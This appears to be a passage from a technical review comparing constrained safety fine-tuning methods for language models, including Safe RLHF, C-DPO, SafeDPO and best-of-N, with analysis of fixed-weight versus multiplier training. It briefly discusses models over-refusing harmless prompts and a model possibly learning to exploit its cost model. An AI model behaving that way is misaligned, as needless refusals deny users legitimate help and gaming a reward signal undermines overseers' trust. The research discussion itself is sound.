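Wachi and colleagues compared their models with all three Beaver models. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 red-team prompts, and several SACPO models did better than Safe RLHF on both. Using separate prompts improves on Dai and colleagues' evaluation, because Wachi and colleagues had found in early tests that GPT-4 rated cautious models as more helpful on red-team prompts than the researchers did. But with 83 prompts, a safety win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

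### Alternating between the multiplier and the model

Liu and colleagues' method, C-DPO, adjusts λ in response to the model's behaviour. It needs trained reward and cost models, a set of response pairs and a cost budget. For the current λ, it ranks the pairs by r − λc and trains a model on them with DPO. It then estimates that model's average cost, raises or lowers λ, and repeats. The developer does not have to know λ beforehand, but each new value requires another round of DPO.

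Liu and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 2,000 BeaverTails prompts and scored them with a reward model and a cost model. They set the cost budget to 0.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 1.78 | 10.63 | 19.72 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 | 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 |
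| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 |

Liu and colleagues consider λ = 0.4 the best setting because it gets the most reward within the budget. That recommendation is doubtful given the standard deviation of the costs. If the costs were normally distributed, nearly half of this model's responses would be unsafe, compared with about one in eight for Beaver-v1. Real costs probably are not normally distributed, so these shares are rough, but the result looks like a clear case of safety compensation. The λ = 1 version is a fairer match for Beaver-v1, with 2.5 points more reward and a cost about two points higher. But C-DPO started from Llama 2 and Beaver-v1 from the older LLaMA, so part of the gain in reward may come from the base model.

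Some of the researchers behind one-shot dualization later developed an iterative version. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) alternate between training the language model on the Lagrangian for the current λ and updating λ. They do this because one-shot methods optimise over all possible probability distributions rather than only the policies a real network can represent. A λ that is right for the ideal policy can therefore leave the trained network above or below the constraint threshold, and a method that never evaluates the trained network cannot correct this. They prove that the alternating method finds the best constrained model up to a gap that depends on how well the network can represent the ideal policy. They tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

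Du and colleagues designed primal-dual DPO to adjust λ automatically without the memory that separate reward and cost models require. It first trains a model π_r on helpfulness preferences, as SACPO does. It then trains the final model on pairs ranked by harm, using a rearranged loss in which π_r supplies the reward information, and updates λ between rounds. The method requires two trained models, whereas C-DPO and one-shot dualization require three: a reward model, a cost model and the final language model.

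For a fixed λ, this rearranged loss is the same as the one in SACPO's second stage. Du and colleagues write it with both π_r and the original reference model, but the reference model's probabilities cancel, leaving

−log σ( (β/λ) × [ log(π(y_s)/π_r(y_s)) − log(π(y_h)/π_r(y_h)) ] )

where y_s is the safer response and y_h the more harmful one. The main practical difference from SACPO is therefore the search for λ. Du and colleagues report that their method outperformed SACPO on PKU-SafeRLHF and TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, but was only comparable to P-SACPO. Averaging the weights of two models may thus work about as well as updating λ, and it is simpler.

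### Reordering the pairs

SafeDPO has no multiplier, reward model or cost model. Kim and colleagues start from the per-response constraint and treat every unsafe response as having a reward of minus infinity. Any safe response then beats any unsafe one, however helpful the unsafe one is. To apply this rule, they edit a set of helpfulness preferences using safe/unsafe labels:

- if the preferred response is safe, they keep the pair;
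- if the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two;
- if both are unsafe, they discard the pair.

They then run DPO on the edited data. A margin, Δ, strengthens the training signal on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. The loss on such a pair becomes −log σ(z − Δ), where z is the difference inside the DPO loss. At z = 2, the push towards the safe response is 12% of its maximum without a margin and 50% with Δ = 2.

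Kim and colleagues prove that the ideal solution is the same for every Δ if the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt. In that solution, unsafe responses have zero probability and z is infinite. Real training stops long before reaching it, so the model's strictness depends on Δ and the length of training, and the developer has no budget to set. Because the method discards pairs of unsafe responses, the model also cannot learn that one unsafe response is much worse than another.

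The earlier XSTest results suggest that swapping pairs makes a model much safer than removing bad examples does, though SafeDPO also refused more harmless prompts. Kim and colleagues used about 27,000 training pairs and tested models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, a wider range than in most work on constrained fine-tuning.

### Leaving the weights frozen

LARA, a method from Chittepu and colleagues, samples responses from the reference model and finds λ with the same dual function as one-shot dualization. It then uses r − λc to guide the choice of responses while the model is in use, without training the language model for safety. The simplest version, best-of-N, generates N complete responses and returns the one with the highest combined score. A developer can change the budget without retraining, but every user request requires generating and scoring N responses.

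Chittepu and colleagues say that the calibrated λ corresponds to the constrained optimum for best-of-N. This is only approximately right, because best-of-N picks the top-scoring response instead of sampling from the optimal policy. In the three-answer example, the calibrated λ of 0.32 gives the safe answer the highest score, so best-of-4 returns it whenever it appears among the four samples, which happens 76% of the time. The average cost is then −0.58 instead of the intended 0.

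The calibration still worked well in their experiments. On Llama-3.2-3B, the calibrated λ was 0.6. Smaller values exceeded the budget, and larger values met it but made responses less helpful. Qwen-2.5-3B showed the same pattern. On 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, best-of-N with this λ was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, according to the unified Beaver models. Methods that apply the score to each token did worse, partly because some of them judge unfinished responses with a scorer built for complete ones.

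GPT-4o-mini rated best-of-N responses similarly with no cost penalty, with the calibrated λ, and with a λ of 2. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's tendency to conflate helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models. That may be part of the reason, but the same judge rated responses from one of the token-level methods as steadily more harmless as λ rose. Another possibility is that best-of-N selects responses that score better on the cost model without being much safer. Human ratings would help decide between these explanations.

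### Comparisons with constrained PPO

The studies that report better results than Safe RLHF mostly compare new models with old ones that someone else trained.

| Study | Same starting model? | Who trained the PPO model | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Yes, Alpaca-7B | Dai and colleagues | Beaver-v1 scorers, GPT-4 Turbo |
| Wachi and colleagues | Yes, Alpaca-7B | Dai and colleagues | GPT-4 |
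| Liu and colleagues | No | Dai and colleagues | Reward and cost models |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes, for SafeDPO | Kim and colleagues | Unified Beaver models, GPT, people |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Yes, Llama-3.2-3B | Chittepu and colleagues | Unified Beaver models, GPT-4o-mini |

In the first three studies, the new methods have a tuning advantage over constrained PPO. Huang and colleagues trained models at eight safety levels, and Wachi and colleagues tried a wide range of weights, but each Beaver model came from a published run whose budget Dai and colleagues had chosen for their own purposes. The comparisons can therefore show the new methods at their best trade-offs between helpfulness and safety, while constrained PPO appears as one fixed point per model. A fair test would require training constrained PPO at several budgets too.

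In the last study, all methods started from the same supervised model, and constrained PPO achieved the best trade-off according to both the Beaver models and GPT-4o-mini. Chittepu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had no obvious reason to favour this result. It comes from one experiment on a small model, but it is evidence against PPO being inherently worse in quality.

Results for the offline methods also vary between research groups. Du and colleagues report that SafeDPO performed significantly worse than their method, and Hounie and colleagues' SafeDPO model was far less safe than Kim and colleagues'. The evidence that offline methods need less memory and generated text is much stronger than the evidence that they improve helpfulness or safety.

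### What fixed preference data leave out

The DPO loss is computed only from the responses in its dataset. If training halves the probability of a preferred response and cuts that of the other response to a tenth, the loss improves because the ratio between them has grown fivefold. But the probability that both lost must go to responses that nobody compared. Some of these may be harmful, and no part of the loss measures that.

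PPO samples from the model as it changes, so a new kind of harmful answer receives a cost soon after it becomes common. Dai and colleagues also wrote attacks against each Beaver model and had people label the results. A dataset collected before training cannot contain failures that first appear during training. Methods that update λ between rounds can detect such failures if they measure the current model's cost, but the update puts more weight on the old pairs, which may be unrelated to the new failure.

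Best-of-N can only select from responses that the reference model writes. If each sample has a 1% chance of being both safe and useful, a set of 16 will include such a response about 15% of the time.

Du and colleagues address the gap in the data with an online version of their method. It collects new preferences during training and adds a bonus for responses unlike those already in the data, so their theoretical guarantees no longer require the original dataset to cover everything. It also brings back some of the computation needed for sampling and requires new labels. Using a cost model to judge the samples would avoid the extra labeling, but if it misjudged an unfamiliar response, the language model would learn from that error. SafeDPO at least learns from labels that people gave to the actual text.

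## Does a constraint beat a single combined reward?

A developer who has a reward model and a cost model could skip the budget and the multiplier, and instead choose a weight ν before training and run ordinary PPO on the combined score r − νc. This scalarized reward needs only one critic, so training involves five networks instead of six, and there is no λ to oscillate. In theory, it can produce the same model as the constrained method.

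### Why both methods can reach the same model

Let J(π) be a model's average reward minus its KL penalty, and let π* be the model with the highest J within the budget. When strong duality holds, there is a multiplier λ* for which the highest value of the Lagrangian over all models equals J(π*). At π* itself, the Lagrangian is

L(π*, λ*) = J(π*) − λ* (E[c] − b)

Since π* is within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so L(π*, λ*) is at least J(π*). No model scores higher than J(π*), so π* must maximise the Lagrangian. The term λ*b is the same for every model, and dropping it leaves

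E[r − λ*c] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Ordinary RLHF maximises exactly this expression when the reward is r − νc and ν = λ*. The KL penalty ensures that only one model maximises it, so perfect training with this fixed weight would produce π*.

Spoor and colleagues state the same equivalence for constrained reinforcement learning in general. They also quote an earlier warning that identifying λ* "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself".

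Any advantage of constrained training must therefore come from something other than the ideal solution. Adjusting λ during a run may find the right weight more efficiently than trial and error. Imperfect training may also produce a better model with a changing weight than with a constant one. Finally, a developer may find it easier to specify a limit than a weight.

### How narrow the useful range of weights can be

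The earlier toy case shows why a good weight can be hard to find. A frank answer has reward 3 and cost 2, a cautious one has reward 1 and cost −1, and the budget is 0. The frank answer therefore has 2 more points of reward and 3 more points of cost. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and β is 0.1, the best policy for a cost weight of ν gives the frank answer with probability σ((2 − 3ν)/β).

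| Weight ν | Frank answers | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 2.99 | 1.98 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 2.76 | 1.64 |
| 0.69 | 33% | 1.66 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | 2% | 1.04 | −0.95 |
| 1 | under 0.01% | 1.00 | −1.00 |

A fixed weight of 0.69 balances frankness and caution, but a developer who tried only 0.5 and 1 might conclude that no fixed weight can, because one model would be almost always frank and the other almost always cautious. In real training the shift is more gradual, because different prompts switch from frank to cautious answers at different weights.

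A developer can also search for the weight by bisection instead of testing a list, since the best policy's average cost never rises as the weight increases. If the search starts with a range of 0.01 to 100 and each run halves it on a logarithmic scale, seven runs narrow the weight down to within about 7%, unless noise causes an error. One round of Safe RLHF training took 10 to 20 hours on eight GPUs, so seven such runs would take 70 to 140 hours. They could all use the same human labels, which cost the Safe RLHF team around $70,000.

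### Where the equivalence fails

The argument depends on strong duality, which can fail when a model cannot mix its ways of answering. Suppose a model must always answer in the same way, and add a measured answer with reward 1.5 and cost 0 to the toy case. The measured answer is now the best choice within the budget. But no fixed weight ν selects it, because it beats the frank answer on r − νc only if ν is above 0.75 and the cautious one only if ν is below 0.5.

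Adjusting the multiplier does not help here, because PPO-Lagrangian still trains on r − λc at every step. It would alternate between frank and cautious answers without selecting the measured one. A penalty that applies only above the budget, like the one in Certifiable Safe RLHF, does select the measured answer once its weight exceeds 0.75. A constraint therefore beats a linear combined reward here, but only with a different training objective from Safe RLHF's.

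A hopping-robot task from Spoor and colleagues may show this problem. In their plot, return (total reward) rose steeply up to a cost of about 25, more slowly up to about 300, and then steeply again. If policies could mix freely and training were perfect, the slope could not rise as the allowed cost grew, because mixing a low-cost policy with a high-cost one would fill in the dip in the middle. Fixed weights would tend to skip the policies in such a dip. However, the team drew this curve from fixed-weight runs and smoothed it across seeds that varied a lot, so the dip may not be real.

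A language model samples its answers, so it can mix them, which should make the problem smaller. The network's limits leave a gap in Zhang and colleagues' proof, and this gap affects both fixed and adjusted weights.

The equivalence also fails for a per-response constraint. In the earlier example with a harmful answer, a safe answer and a refusal, forbidding every response with a positive cost produces a mixture that no weight on the ordinary cost can reproduce, because a higher weight also favours refusals over safe answers.

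However, a different combined reward can come close even with a constant weight, if that weight is large and the reward uses RePO's penalty, which ignores costs below zero. So in this example, the shape of the penalty matters more than whether its weight changes during training.

The multiplier has a more practical advantage when optimisation is imperfect. It can be adjusted during the run according to how unsafe the model's outputs are, whereas a developer who fixes the weight in advance learns only afterwards that it was wrong.

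### Safe RLHF against seven fixed weights

Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with fixed weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and on harmlessness. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 put too much emphasis on helpfulness, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 put too much on harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 were more balanced, but the team reports smaller improvements with them than with Safe RLHF.

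The team calls the fixed-weight method "reward shaping" and cites a 1999 paper about changes to the reward that leave the best policy unchanged. The name is misleading because subtracting νc is meant to change the best policy.

The equivalence argument makes this result surprising. If all the runs had trained perfectly with the same KL penalty, Safe RLHF's model would lie on the reward-cost curve formed by the fixed-weight models. A result above that curve must come from something outside the theory, such as the training path, the settings or how the models were compared.

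One possible explanation is that Safe RLHF, which can settle on any weight, reached a better one than the seven on the list. The list has no weights between 0.5 and 1, between 1 and 2, or between 2 and 5. In the toy case, the weight that meets the budget falls between 0.5 and 1.

The choice of judge may also explain Safe RLHF's lead. The equivalence concerns scores from the reward model and the cost model, but the comparison used GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4 may prefer one of two models with the same average scores, for instance if the other has learned to exploit the cost model. Safe RLHF could therefore have a higher win rate under GPT-4 without achieving a better combination of r and c.

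Chance may also have affected the results. Dai and colleagues do not report how many times they trained at each weight or how much the results varied between runs. With only one run per weight, a model could easily land in the wrong place relative to its neighbours on the curve.

The choice of checkpoints could also favour the adjusted multiplier. For every method, the team evaluated models from different points in each run and looked for one that had trained enough without over-optimising. But λ changes during a Safe RLHF run, so its checkpoints can represent several balances between helpfulness and harm. Choosing among them is a little like searching over weights, whereas each fixed-weight run uses only one.

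A sharper test would be to train a new model with the weight fixed at the value where λ settles in a Safe RLHF run. If the new model matched Safe RLHF, the advantage would come from finding that weight. If it did worse over several repeated runs, the advantage would come from changing the weight during training.

### The KL penalty in the fixed-weight runs

The seven fixed-weight runs may also have differed from Safe RLHF in how closely they kept the model to the reference model. In Safe RLHF's equations, the weights on reward and cost add up to one, and the KL penalty coefficient stays at β/2, or 0.05. Dai and colleagues do not give the KL setting for the fixed-weight runs. If they used r − νc as the reward in ordinary PPO with β still at 0.1, the coefficient was β/(1 + ν) once the weights are rescaled to add up to one.

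| Fixed weight ν | Share of weight on cost | KL strength | Compared with Safe RLHF's 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.099 | 2 times as strong |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.067 | 1.3 times as strong |
| 1 | 50% | 0.050 | Equal |
| 2 | 67% | 0.033 | Two thirds as strong |
| 5 | 83% | 0.017 | One third as strong |
| 10 | 91% | 0.009 | About one fifth as strong |
| 100 | 99% | 0.001 | About one fiftieth as strong |

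In that case, a model trained with a high weight on cost, such as ν = 100, was also only weakly restrained from drifting away from the reference model. Over-optimisation is most likely when a model drifts far, so the poor result at ν = 100 would be weak evidence about the effect of the weight alone. The supervised loss on Alpaca's example answers would also count for less at high weights, unless the code rescaled the reward and cost signals.

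This would not explain all seven results. At ν = 1 the two penalties were equal, and that model still did worse than Safe RLHF. At ν = 0.01 and 0.5 the penalty was stronger than Safe RLHF's, so excessive drift is an unlikely cause.

The answer also depends on which equations the experiments followed. The team later published a version that includes the full KL penalty in both the reward and the cost signal, where the first version included half. Under the later version, Safe RLHF's penalty would be 0.1 at every λ, and all seven fixed-weight runs in the table would have had a weaker penalty than Safe RLHF. But if the fixed-weight runs divided r − νc by 1 + ν before subtracting the penalty, their penalty was always 0.1, which is twice Safe RLHF's penalty under the first version and equal to it under the second.

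The team released code for the fixed-weight method, so it should be possible to find out. To match a constant strength of 0.05, a fixed-weight run needs a coefficient of 0.05 × (1 + ν). That is 0.1 at ν = 1, 0.15 at ν = 2 and about 5 at ν = 100.

### Comparisons with better-tuned weights

Moskovitz and colleagues' experiment with GPT-2 is the fairest comparison on a language model, because it gave both approaches the same number of tuning runs. The constrained method did better, but its multipliers can turn negative, unlike Safe RLHF's, so the result does not apply directly to Safe RLHF.

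Spoor and colleagues tuned the fixed weights much more than the adjusted multipliers. They chose the weights from a sweep that took up 2,000 of the study's 2,480 runs, but used only one configuration each for the additive rule and the controller.

Despite this, the fixed weight was the best of the three methods in only two of 16 comparisons. That count makes it look worse than it was, because it had to beat both other methods at once. When paired with the fixed weight alone under the same criterion, the additive rule won eight comparisons and lost six, and neither method met the limit in the other two. The controller won seven against the fixed weight and lost five, and neither met the limit in the other four. These margins are too small to show that adjusting the multiplier is generally better.

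The running tasks show why the fixed weight often lost. The table gives the average return and cost for a cost limit of 25.

| Robot | Fixed weight: return (cost) | Additive rule: return (cost) | Controller: return (cost) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Walker2d | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
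| Ant | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |

With a fixed weight, every robot's cost stayed far below the limit. A slightly lower weight might have earned the Hopper and Walker2d policies more return. Adjusting the multiplier in response to the measured cost brought the cost closer to the limit, although it exceeded the limit in three cases. Even a sweep of 25 fixed weights did not reliably find one that brought the cost up to the limit.

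HalfCheetah is an exception. At a limit of 25, the fixed weight earned a higher return than the additive rule, with about a fifth of its cost. At a limit of 400, the fixed weight earned a return of 4,089 with a cost of 284, compared with 2,940 and 315 for the additive rule and 3,366 and 387 for the controller. So a constant weight can train a better policy than a changing one, but this result is uncertain because the fixed weight's return at the limit of 400 had a standard deviation of 1,972 across the ten seeds.

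Spoor and colleagues rescaled the cost gradient at every update to the size of the reward gradient, so these runs are also not a pure test of r − νc. If the cost gradient was half as large as the reward gradient, a multiplier of 1 acted like a weight of 2 at that update. Even with their "fixed" weight, the effective trade-off between reward and cost therefore changed during training.

A developer who wants a model at one known limit can get it from one adjusted run, if that run succeeds. A sweep takes more runs but shows how much reward the model would lose with each reduction in cost. Spoor and colleagues similarly recommend testing constrained methods at several limits, because a limit can be very restrictive in one range and barely matter in another.

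### Whether a limit is easier to state than a weight

What a budget permits varies with the cost model and the mix of prompts, even if a budget of 0 sounds easier to understand than a weight of 0.69. The choice between a weight and a budget affects when the developer has to retune.

| Change between runs | Effect on a fixed weight | Effect on a budget |
|---|---|---|
| All reward scores double | Cost counts half as much | None, because λ rises |
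| All cost scores double | Cost counts twice as much | None at b = 0, looser at b = −3 |
| All cost scores rise by 1 | None | Stricter |
| Training adds harmless prompts with very low costs | None on the other prompts | Looser on risky prompts |

In the toy case, doubling the rewards while keeping ν at 0.69 makes the model frank nearly all the time, and its average cost rises from 0 to 2. With a budget of 0 on average cost, λ would move to about 1.36 and the model would still be frank a third of the time. The difference matters when a developer trains a new reward model for every round, as Safe RLHF did.

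A fixed weight on harm is safer than an average harm budget when the mix of prompts changes. Under an average budget, adding harmless prompts can allow more harm on risky ones. With a fixed weight, the best policy for r − νc on one prompt doesn't depend on the other prompts. In practice all prompts share one network, so training on some will still affect the others, but the penalty for harm stays the same.

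A fixed weight also works when the cost scale has no reliable zero, whereas a budget requires one. When the Safe RLHF team trained a cost model on harmlessness rankings alone, its scores predicted the safe/unsafe labels with 55.4% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and the team could find no usable threshold for a constraint. That model could still have supplied the cost in r − νc. But it also ranked pairs less accurately than the cost model trained on both rankings and labels (69.5% compared with 74.47%), so the labels are useful with either a fixed weight or a constraint.

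### Combined rewards that developers use

Girgis and colleagues say that people who fine-tune large models commonly set the reward weights by hand and keep them fixed throughout training. They also say that Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, balances helpfulness and harmlessness but typically combines them into one reward for PPO-style training. Their remarks are about large models in general, and they did not survey how companies train for safety.

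Developers' combined rewards are often more sophisticated than r − νc. Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, switched between two scores. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was marked as safety-related or the response's safety score fell below a threshold, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Dai and colleagues group Llama 2 with methods that require manual adjustment of the weights, but with a switch, unlike a weighted sum, helpfulness cannot make up for a very low safety score.

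OpenAI's safe-completion training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, multiplies the two scores instead. An unsafe response earns almost no reward however helpful it is, while a safe one earns more for being more helpful. The table applies the switch and the product to three invented responses, with scores between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.15 for the switch.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Switch, ordinary prompt | Switch, safety prompt | Product |
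|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Safe, useful answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

On an ordinary prompt, both rewards favour the safe, useful answer by a wide margin. On a prompt marked as safety-related, the switch leaves out helpfulness and favours the refusal. This can encourage over-refusal if developers mark too many harmless prompts as safety-related, or if the safety model scores a refusal above a careful answer. A linear reward that subtracts ν × (1 − safety) from helpfulness has a similar weakness, because the refusal gets the highest reward when ν exceeds 6.

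The product can still favour a harmful answer over a refusal when a prompt has no safe and useful answer. If the harmful answer had a safety score of 0.12 instead of 0.05, its reward would be 0.108, slightly more than the refusal's 0.1. The designer can prevent this by giving refusals more credit for helpfulness when they include an explanation or suggest a safe alternative. The product also cannot fall below zero, so it cannot penalise a catastrophic answer much more than a moderately harmful one.

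OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, keep a weighted sum but add more detailed information about the response:

total reward = reward model's score + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

A language model grades each f, which measures how well the response fits a simple description, such as containing an apology or judging the user. The designers decide which kind of response each type of request should get, then fit the weights so that the total reward ranks those responses above the others. The weights stay fixed during reinforcement learning. These rules can directly reward a considerate refusal over a curt one, whereas a single cost score distinguishes them only if the cost model has learned the difference.

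A related design counts one objective toward the reward only if another score reaches a minimum. Girgis and colleagues report that GDPO, the method without learned multipliers in their mathematics test, supports this. In safety training, a developer could use it to give no credit for helpfulness unless a response is safe enough.

These designs all deal with harm one response at a time, which avoids safety compensation without a second critic. None of them sets a budget for average harm or adjusts a multiplier to meet it, and none fixes the share of unsafe responses in advance. The developer has to measure that share after training and change the reward if it is too high.

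A developer could combine the two approaches by using the product of helpfulness and safety as the main reward and adding a limit on the unsafe rate for risky prompts. The multiplier would stay at zero if the product already kept the model within the limit, and would rise only if it didn't. Comparing this combination with the product alone, at the same KL strength and from the same starting model, would test what a constraint adds to a well-designed reward. Safe RLHF's comparison with r − νc could not test this, because a linear reward is a weaker baseline.
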